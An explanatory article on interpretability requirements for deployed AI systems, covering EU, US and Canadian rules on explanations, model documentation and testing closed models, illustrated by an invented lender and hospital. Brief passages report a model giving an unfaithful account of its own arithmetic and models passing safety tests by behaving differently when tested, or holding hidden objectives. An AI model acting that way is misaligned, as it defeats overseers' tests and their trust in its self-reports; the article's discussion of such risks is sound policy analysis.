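# Interpretability Requirements for Deployed AI Systems and What They Cost

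## What it means to open a model or leave it closed

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. The subject exists because of machine learning, a way of programming in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until its results fit a body of example data. This produces a model whose steps nobody has written down. An organisation that wants to use a model therefore has to decide whether somebody must first understand how it works internally, or whether it may remain closed, meaning that people use it and judge it only by its inputs, outputs and documentation. An interpretability requirement is a rule, in a statute, a contract or an organisation's own policy, that demands some account of how the model works.

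A deployed AI system usually involves two organisations. The provider builds the model or system and supplies it to others, while the deployer uses it in its own work and is responsible for that use. Inspection means examining a model's internal numbers rather than testing its outputs. The provider can do this, but the deployer often lacks access to those numbers.

### Two invented cases

Two examples recur from here on. Both are inventions, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

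Case A is a lender whose model scores 500,000 loan applications a year from 40 inputs, such as income, existing debts and length of employment. It is a boosted-tree model, a long series of small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is income below 30,000?) with a number at the end. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by earlier trees. An applicant's score is the sum of all the trees' numbers. The lender has the complete model and can print every tree.

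Case B is a hospital group that receives a million messages a year from patients and uses a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text, to sort them by urgency. A vendor runs the model on its own computers and replaces it twice a year. The hospital group sends each message to the vendor and gets back a label, but doesn't see the computation that produced it. At an error rate of 1%, which might look respectable in a test report, the model would mislabel 10,000 messages a year.

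### What is inside a trained model

A neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, adjusts the sums slightly and passes them on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every message. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so a message about chest pain and a message about a repeat prescription produce different activations from the same weights. In Case A, the questions in the trees and the numbers at their ends correspond to the weights.

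All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can check any step, but that is not enough to understand the model. Developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not typically decide the values of the weights. These values also interact, so the effect of one depends on many others. The boosted trees show this on a small scale. A reader can follow any single tree in seconds, but the influence of income on the score is spread across several hundred trees and changes with the other 39 inputs.

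Large neural networks add a further difficulty, because the individual numbers often have no meaning of their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that a single unit in a network often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, rather than to one concept such as "pain". A high reading on that unit therefore does not show which of them is present. There are also too many numbers to follow. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) argues that people cannot comprehend a system by tracking billions of low-level parts, and need some way to group the parts into larger pieces they can reason about.

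An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow its calculation directly. One example is a credit scorecard that adds up points from a dozen rows.

### Three kinds of account

People who ask for an explanation of a model can want different things. A refused applicant wants the reasons for one output. A manager deciding whether to buy the system wants a description of its overall behaviour, including what it does with different kinds of input, how often it is wrong, and for whom. An engineer may want a mechanistic account, which describes the computation inside the model that causes a behaviour and has been tested by changing that computation and observing the effect.

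The last of these is demanding because of the test it must pass. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition with four conditions, none of which an account meets just by being plausible: the account must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that could turn out false.

Having one kind of account does not supply the others. A model's reason for an answer, for example, may not describe how it computed that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described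 the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation correctly justifies the answer but is not "faithful", the usual term for an explanation that matches what the model actually computed.

The same caution applies to a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method generates afterwards. Case A's lender would probably use this kind of explanation for the reasons in its refusal letters. Even a faithful explanation of one decision doesn't show how the model behaves overall. A letter may correctly state that low income counted most in one applicant's refusal, but nobody could learn from it whether the model gives lower scores to people born abroad.

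It is possible to know everything a network outputs without knowing how it computes those outputs. Researchers often study networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 plus 6 makes 2. Earlier work had found networks that turn each number into an angle on a circle and add the angles, a procedure known as the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar structure tend to use a different procedure, the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two positions on the circle. Small changes in a network's design switch it from one procedure to the other. If both networks add correctly, they give the same answers, so even a full table of those answers would not show which procedure each one uses.

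How different the Clock and the Pizza are depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that both are low-level variants of one more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The example still shows that the network's answers alone did not reveal its internal parts, which someone would need to know to repair or alter it. It does not prove that equal behaviour always hides deep differences.

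A mechanistic account also has gaps: it doesn't measure how often a model is right, and it may not give people a reason they can use. Anthropic's researchers asked the same model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced Texas with California in that step, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. The experiment properly tested the mechanism, but it doesn't show how many capitals the model gets right. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what current methods find, whereas a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

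### Who asks, and what for

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) proposed asking to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. They distinguished six roles around a machine learning system, including its creators, those who act on its outputs, those affected by the decisions and those who examine the system. The table matches their roles and the audiences that Orgad and colleagues list to the three kinds of account.

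| Who asks | What they are trying to do | What serves them best |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Challenge a decision, or get a better one next time | Reasons for one output, in everyday terms |
| Deployers | Decide when to rely on an output and when to override it | Overall behaviour, plus reasons in doubtful cases |
| Maintainers, who keep the system working after release | Find out why it fails and repair it | Overall behaviour over time; a mechanistic account if the repair means changing the model |
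| Providers | Improve the model and remove unwanted behaviour | Overall behaviour and a mechanistic account |
| Auditors | Check the system against a standard, or reconstruct an incident | Overall behaviour by group, and reasons for the disputed outputs |
| Regulators | Enforce rules across many organisations | System-level summaries that they can compare |

Zednik describes what different people need to know about a loan system much like Case A, and little of it concerns the inside of the model. The clerk who enters the data needs to know that the date of birth goes in with the year first. The colleague who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An applicant wants to know which factors counted. An examiner must find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Only the engineers, who may have to remove that association,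 need to know which variables inside the model carry it. Zednik observes that several of the others need to look at the world the system learned from in order to understand it.

The people involved with a system can have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a loan applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who know too much will game the system. They also give a separate role to the people whose records were used as training data, who may never learn that the system exists.

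A job title is also a poor guide to what someone will understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), an analysis of 58 papers on interpretability systems and their users, separates a person's role from their knowledge and counts practical experience as knowledge. A triage nurse in Case B may know nothing about neural networks and still be the first to notice that messages from diabetic patients are repeatedly missorted.

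In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical uses, Ward suggests that developers mostly need to understand a model's general logic while they design it, and that explanations of single decisions become more important once the system is in operation, for instance after an accident.

### Opacity, secrecy, complexity and training

A model is opaque to a person who has no usable account of how it reaches its outputs. Zednik takes the idea that opacity is relative to a person from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that it depends on what that person knows at a particular time. The same model can be clear enough to its engineers and opaque to a patient.

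People often use "opacity" to refer to one of its causes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes up the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and machine learning at scale. Burrell separated these causes because they call for different remedies.

Secrecy can make even the simplest model opaque. If a lender keeps its one-page scorecard secret, applicants have no account of its decisions, and disclosing the scorecard would give them one. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that commentators overstate the importance of technical opacity and overlook deliberate opacity, which firms defend by citing trade secrets or the risk of gaming. They argue that even when no one can follow a model, a firm can disclose what data it was trained on, the main design choices,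 and how its errors are distributed across groups. The hospital in Case B could ask its vendor for all of this. But even full access to a large model's weights may not reveal why a particular output occurred, as *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues.

Plainer writing or a knowledgeable adviser will help readers who lack training, but only up to a point. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a system in principle but cannot do so in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to examine.

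Complexity is a property of the system that often causes opacity, but the two are different. A rulebook with 5,000 written rules is complex, yet a nurse could look up the rule that sent a given message to the urgent pile. The modular-addition networks had a task that can be described in one sentence, but it took research to discover how they did it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between failing to understand how a finished model gets from input to output and failing to understand how training produced that model. A provider that wants to prevent a fault from returning in the next version has reason to care about both.

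### The two positions

One school holds that somebody must understand a model's internals before anyone uses it where mistakes do serious harm. Cynthia Rudin is its best-known advocate. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises her argument as being that people in such settings may need to examine the basis of a decision, add facts missing from the data, catch errors and let those affected object. She recommends using inherently interpretable models from the start. Large language models have no such substitute, so the argument for understanding their internals rests more on what tests can miss. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to behave differently on inputs that look like tests. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes the same view of the gravest risks, such as hidden objectives,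 but concedes that mechanistic methods are not yet mature enough to make up on their own for what tests miss. Taken strictly, the position would keep large language models out of high-stakes work for now.

The other school would let a component stay closed if somebody has specified what it should do, tested that it does so, and monitors it in use. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues for this position in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. He says doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs, and nobody fully knows how most of them work, but trials have shown that they help. For an AI model, too, he thinks "judicious testing should be enough." He makes an exception for systems that automatically deny people loans, jobs, bail or housing, and wants the law to require a causal explanation from them. By that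 rule, Case A's lender would have to explain its decisions to applicants, while Case B's model might stay closed because it doesn't deny anyone anything. But a patient whose urgent message waits at the bottom of the queue might not see the difference.

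## What the rules require to be explained

In both the European Union and the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must explain the decision to them, so the law already does part of what Shah wanted. Outside lending, the duty to explain is harder to find and depends on what the system does, whether the organisation built it or only uses it, and where the affected people live. Some of the rules are statutes, while others are guidance that an organisation may depart from without penalty.

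### High-risk systems in the EU

Most of the duties to explain in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these by use, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems for emergency healthcare triage. Others, such as AI systems that are medical devices, can qualify through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

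In July 2026 the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act to postpone these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

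The Act also exempts systems that were already on the market or in use before the relevant date until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that leaves its 2026 model unchanged may therefore be exempt from these duties for years, but Case B's vendor probably won't be, because it replaces its model twice a year.

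### Interpreting an output and explaining a mechanism

Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer. Its central requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, is that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the system's outputs.

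Interpreting an output requires much less information than explaining the mechanism behind it. A nurse in Case B needs to know what the label "urgent" covers, how often the model misses an urgent message, and which kinds of message it handles badly. Good testing and clear writing can provide all of this information. The nurse does not learn what computation produced the label, and Article 13's list of contents does not mention weights or activations.

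The narrower reading of Article 13, that it requires only a guide to reading the outputs, fits the text better because the article ties transparency to what the deployer needs to interpret and use the output. But the same sentence concerns the transparency of the system's "operation", and a court might one day take that word to require more.

Article 14, on human oversight, similarly requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The provider has to consider such tools, but the Article doesn't name any or require one that examines the model's internals.

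### What goes in the provider's file

The Act comes closer to the model's internals in its requirements for technical documentation, which the provider must prepare before release and keep available to the authorities for ten years afterwards. Deployers and the public have no general right to see it. According to point 2 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, how its software components fit together, the training data, and the tests, with signed reports. The provider must also record any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

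The list includes "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a model's weights, or their equivalent in Case A's trees. The lender could rank its 40 inputs by importance and describe the main training settings, but it could not usefully state the relevance of every number in several hundred trees. For a language model with billions of weights, meeting the literal requirement would be impossible. The workable interpretation is that the provider must explain the role of the main variables and settings, which requires much less than tracing how they cause a particular behaviour.

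According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, have full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. They get the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Source code is less revealing than it sounds, because a neural network's code describes how to run the network but does not normally contain its weights.

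Notified bodies, the outside assessors that certify some systems, may ask for the trained model and its relevant parameters once every other reasonable means of assessing the system has failed. Credit scoring and emergency triage systems under Annex III do not go through a notified body because their providers assess their own systems. Where the power does apply, it lets an assessor examine the model but does not require the provider to have understood it.

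### A right to an explanation, and when it starts

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output has the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from that deployer. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

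It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation starts. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general date of application stayed at 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus gave Article 86 no separate date, so the right appears to exist already. But the Article applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027. The relief for older systems also supports the later date because it limits how the whole Act applies to them. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, preparing explanations now is less risky for deployers than waiting.

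BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations under the Article to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the same right. In a commentary, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the Article to have limited practical effect because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already grants a similar right. The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person took with the system's help.

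### The 10-euro phone contract

There is now an authoritative interpretation of the older right, from a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as too great a risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency resisted, citing a trade secret.

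The information it gave CK made matters more confusing. It gave her a score that indicated very good credit and explained that certain data about her had received "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get much more, including the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

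The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is binding across the EU. It requires the organisation that controls the data to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The judges reasoned that its main purpose is to enable people to dispute an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

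Given that purpose, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible to the person who has to use it. The judges added that a system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. They suggested that the Vienna court might, for example, accept an account of how much a change in the person's data would have altered the result. Case A's lender could tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their monthly income had been 300 euros higher. The lender can find this out by running the model again with a different income, without tracing its trees.

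The words "actually applied" limit that freedom by ruling out an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't match what the system did. In effect, the ruling requires a faithful explanation, although the judges did not say how to prove that it is faithful. They also held that if the Vienna court finds that the score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company must explain why.

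The ruling requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting it may see. It also bars blanket rules such as Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Deployers that buy closed components may have nothing to hand over unless their contract with the vendor gives them access to the information.

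### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot satisfy Regulation B with the common answers that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. These duties are binding even when the lender uses a complicated model.

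The reasons a lender gives must be the real ones, but they can be short. The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its reasons from the factors the system scored. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a complete reason. The applicant learns less than under the EU ruling, which requires an account of the procedure. Under either rule, the lender needs a reliable way to identify the factors that mattered, which is itself a technical problem when the model has several hundred interacting trees.

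The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 said that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, as part of a wider withdrawal that, according to the law firm Steptoe, included many documents interpreting the Act and Regulation B. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), advised that lenders may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those aren't the true reasons. The CFPB now labels its page for that circular as archived, which does not withdraw it. Lenders gain little from either change, because the circulars were policy statements and the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

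A 2026 revision of Regulation B also left in place the duty to tell each refused applicant why. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, effective from 21 July 2026, and none concerns refusal notices. One does affect descriptions of a model's overall behaviour. The revised rule no longer recognises disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. NCLC, a consumer-law advocacy group, objects that the three changes gut the Act's core protections. Lenders now have less reason under this Act to check whether a model's seemingly neutral inputs disadvantage a whole group, though other federal and state laws may still require that check.

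### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also answer to supervisors, who care whether a faulty model could lose the bank money. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

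In the agencies' guidance, interpretability is one option among several. Banks should check a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. For some models, this may involve examining the underlying theory. For others, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore validate a boosted-tree model by benchmarking it against a simpler one and comparing its predictions with later loan defaults, without explaining its internals.

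The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to validate a model it buys, understand the model's design and development data, and monitor its results. They exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that these systems are new and changing quickly. Banks have to cover them through general risk management instead, so the most opaque models in a bank currently have the least specific guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, issued the same guidance in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which mentions plans to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI.

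Canada's federal financial supervisor sets a different scope in its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025. The guideline applies from 1 May 2027 to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers as well as banks. It expressly covers AI and machine learning methods, as well as models from outside suppliers. Under the guideline, institutions should consider explainability in proportion to a model's risk. The guideline is not a statute, but it has more practical weight than SR 26-2 because the supervisor uses it when examining institutions.

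### Clinical software in the United States

Transparency can determine whether hospital software counts as a medical device. A 2016 US law exempts clinical software that meets four conditions. The last is that health professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026.

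The FDA looks for a plain-language description of the software's inputs, its logic or methods, and the data and testing that support it, together with the patient information behind the recommendation. None of this is a mechanistic account. A developer that cannot or will not provide this information may still sell the software, but has to treat it as a device. The FDA's review of a device centres on evidence that it is safe and effective, which fits Shah's view that testing can stand in for understanding. Under US law, the developer can therefore either let clinicians check the reasoning or show the regulator that the product works.

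### Rules for the largest models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, so far mainly require disclosure rather than mechanistic evidence, even though hidden objectives are among the risks that worry their drafters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. A developer can comply with either law by describing its tests and safeguards.

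The EU's AI Act requires more. Providers of general-purpose models must document the model's architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training data and, as in Annex IV, the relevance of its different parameters. They must give a shorter version to companies that build the models into their own products. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply, and commits signatories with the riskiest models to evaluate them and report on the risks. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluations of a model, and can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The EU does not require providers to understand a model mechanistically before releasing it.

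The US federal government has concentrated on early access to models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though Lawfare argues that the government's later conduct has produced one in practice. Early access lets officials test a model, but it doesn't require the developer to explain how the model works.

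### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Force and date | Can it be met without inspecting internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider owes deployer usable outputs, instructions and means of oversight | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2 | Provider owes authorities a file on logic, design, data and tests | Binding from the same dates | Yes, unless "parameters" is read literally |
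| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer owes affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Binding; August 2026 on its face, arguably December 2027 | Yes |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Data controller owes affected person the procedure and principles actually applied | Binding now | Usually, if the explanation is faithful |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender owes refused applicant specific principal reasons | Binding now | Usually, if the reasons are the real ones |
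| SR 26-2 | Bank is advised to validate its models, including vendors' models | Not enforceable; April 2026 | Yes |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Financial institution answers to its supervisor for model risk | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 | Yes, depending on risk |
| FDA clinical decision support guidance | Developer gives clinicians a basis they can review, or treats the software as a device | Guidance on a binding law; January 2026 | Yes |
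| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developer owes the public and the state safety disclosures | Binding from January 2026 and January 2027 | Yes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider owes documentation to authorities and to companies that build on the model | Binding since August 2025; code voluntary | Yes, unless "parameters" is read literally |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developer offers the government early access | Voluntary on its face | Yes |

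For Case A, most of the law is already in force. In the EU, the GDPR already requires the lender to be able to explain a fully automated refusal. If the lender built the model itself, it is both provider and deployer under the AI Act, so once the Act applies to its model, it will have to write the Annex IV file as well as answer applicants. In the United States, it must send specific reasons with its refusals or on request, and if it is a large bank, it will probably follow SR 26-2 too. It could do all of this with the model, its data and a sound method for finding the factors that mattered. None of these rules requires it to replace its boosted trees with a scorecard.

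Case B is less certain, starting with its classification. Sorting routine messages may not count as "emergency" triage, even though some of the messages describe emergencies. FPF notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027. If the software is a medical device, the Annex I date of August 2028 may apply instead. The hospital group should also check what its vendor is selling. If the group turns a general-purpose system not intended for medical use into a triage tool, it may legally become the provider and have to produce the documentation it would otherwise have received. The original provider must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

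A patient whose message waited too long because it was mislabeled has a weaker claim to an explanation than a refused borrower. Under the GDPR, the patient would have to show that the label itself was a fully automated decision with significant effects. That argument has some support in SCHUFA, an earlier credit case in which the Court of Justice treated a score as a decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. In the United States, the FDA's condition protects the nurse's ability to check the basis for the software's label, but gives the patient no right to an explanation.

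### Whether any rule demands a mechanistic account

People on both sides of the interpretability debate often say that no major rule yet requires a mechanistic account, and this is true of the rules above. The closest provisions are the documentation of parameters, the last-resort access to a trained model, and the GDPR's demand for the principles "actually applied". A provider or deployer could satisfy each of these without changing the model's computation and observing the effect, which is the test a mechanistic account must pass.

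A model's internals can still matter legally. A lender that gives false reasons has broken the rule however carefully it tested the model's accuracy, and examining the model may be the only way to discover that the reasons were false. Some EU requirements could also become stricter as the science improves. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must give providers information and technical access "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art", and the Commission may amend Annex IV in the light of technical progress. If inspection methods become reliable enough, the Commission could add mechanistic evidence to the provider's file without a new AI Act.

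## How much testing from outside can show

A deployer can satisfy nearly all of these rules without anyone examining the model's internals, so most of what the deployer knows about the model will come from tests. Tests can support an exact statement about how often a model fails. But a lower tolerable failure rate requires more testing, and the statement applies only to the version of the model and the kind of input tested.

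### The closed-component procedure

An organisation that leaves a model closed starts by writing down what the model is for. In Case B, the hospital group might specify that the model sorts messages written in English by adult patients into "urgent" and "routine", and does nothing else. Testers then know what counts as an error, and managers know that using the model on messages about children would be a new use that needs its own tests.

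Next, the organisation should set an acceptance threshold before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. For the hospital, the dangerous error is a miss, an urgent message that the model labels routine. The overall error rate is a poor measure of misses, since most errors may be routine messages marked urgent, which only waste a nurse's time. Suppose the hospital requires fewer than 1 miss in every 10,000 urgent messages.

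To test the model, the hospital then draws messages at random from its own mail, and clinicians decide which are urgent without seeing the model's labels.

The organisation also limits what the model can do, so that its errors cause less harm. The hospital could send every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, however the model labels it, and have staff read all the routine messages by the end of the day. If the model labelled an urgent message as routine, the patient would then wait some hours rather than a week. Limits like these are often cheaper than more testing, and they also reduce the harm from failures that nobody thought to test for.

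After release, clinicians keep checking a random sample of the model's labels. Before release, the hospital should decide what result would make it withdraw the model, who can order the withdrawal, and how nurses would sort the messages in the meantime. If nobody is left who can sort them by hand, the hospital cannot in practice withdraw the model. Banks that follow the Federal Reserve's guidance validate and monitor vendors' models in much the same way.

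### How other industries treat parts they cannot open

Makers of medical devices regularly build on software that other companies wrote, and the rules for doing so are a close precedent for building on a closed AI model. The international standard IEC 62304 calls a component "software of unknown provenance" if its developers left no adequate records of how they made it. According to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, a reference page on the standard, the device maker must identify each such component, document the requirements that apply to it, evaluate its known faults and manage the risks of using it.

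The amount of work depends on a safety class. Class A covers software that cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, Class B software that could contribute to a minor injury, and Class C software that could contribute to a death or serious injury. The maker considers safeguards outside the software when assigning the class, so limiting what a component can do may also reduce the paperwork. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which concerns quality assurance for a radiotherapy unit, reports a major difference in time and cost between Class A and Class B.

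Following IEC's *Medical device software* (2006) does not show that a device works, because the standard excludes validation and final release from its scope. For those, US device makers can turn to FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), nonbinding guidance on bought-in software. It recommends that the maker test the device with the exact version of the component that the device will use, validate the device again for every other version allowed, and supply a list of known defects. Ideally, the device checks at start-up that the right version is present and, if not, warns the operator and shuts down safely. When a component changes, the maker should retest the whole system, because the new version introduces logic the maker cannot see.

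The FDA says outside tests may support "some validation claims", but it wants more for the riskiest devices. If a flaw could kill or seriously injure someone, the device maker should also show that the component's developer used sound methods, and that the component will still have support if the developer drops it. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret from the device maker can file them directly with the FDA. AI vendors could use a similar arrangement, showing a regulator how they built a model while keeping the model closed to the hospital.

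Language models fit this precedent imperfectly. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* notes that many open-source models would count as software of unknown provenance, and argues that companies building medical products on them need new documentation from the original developers. An operating system usually has a version number and a list of known bugs, and a device maker can keep it unchanged until it has tested an update. But Case B's model runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can change it without the hospital installing anything, and no one could list all the messages it gets wrong.

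### The zero-failure bound

To work out how many urgent messages the hospital has to test, let p be the chance that the model misses one, and assume that p is the same for every message and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. The chance of getting one message right is 1 − p, so the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that misses 1 in 10,000 would get through 1,000 urgent messages without a miss about 90% of the time, so passing such a short test proves very little.

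The hospital needs a test so long that a model this bad would pass it only 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. It therefore sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, the answer is close to 3 divided by p. For a p of 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956, so the model must label that many urgent messages without a miss. If a clinician spends two minutes on each message, the work takes about 1,000 hours.

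| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent messages needed with no misses | Urgent messages needed with one miss | Clinician hours with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | 10,000 |

If the model misses just one of the 29,956 messages, the hospital can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 6,300. To support the original claim with one miss, it needs about 47,400 messages, or 1,580 hours, and it should have planned the longer test from the start. If it extends the test only after seeing a miss, a model that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension adds a second way to pass.

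Good models can fail the test too. A model that misses 1 in 20,000, half the tolerated rate, would get through all 29,956 messages without a miss only about 22% of the time, so a model has to be much better than the threshold to pass reliably.

The 1,000 hours also don't include finding the urgent messages. If 3% of messages are urgent, clinicians would have to read about a million of them, a full year's worth, which would take about 33,000 hours. They can't use the model to pick out the urgent ones, because they are looking for the urgent messages it misses. Medical records could help, for example by showing which patients went to an emergency department soon after writing, but this would find only the misses that ended badly.

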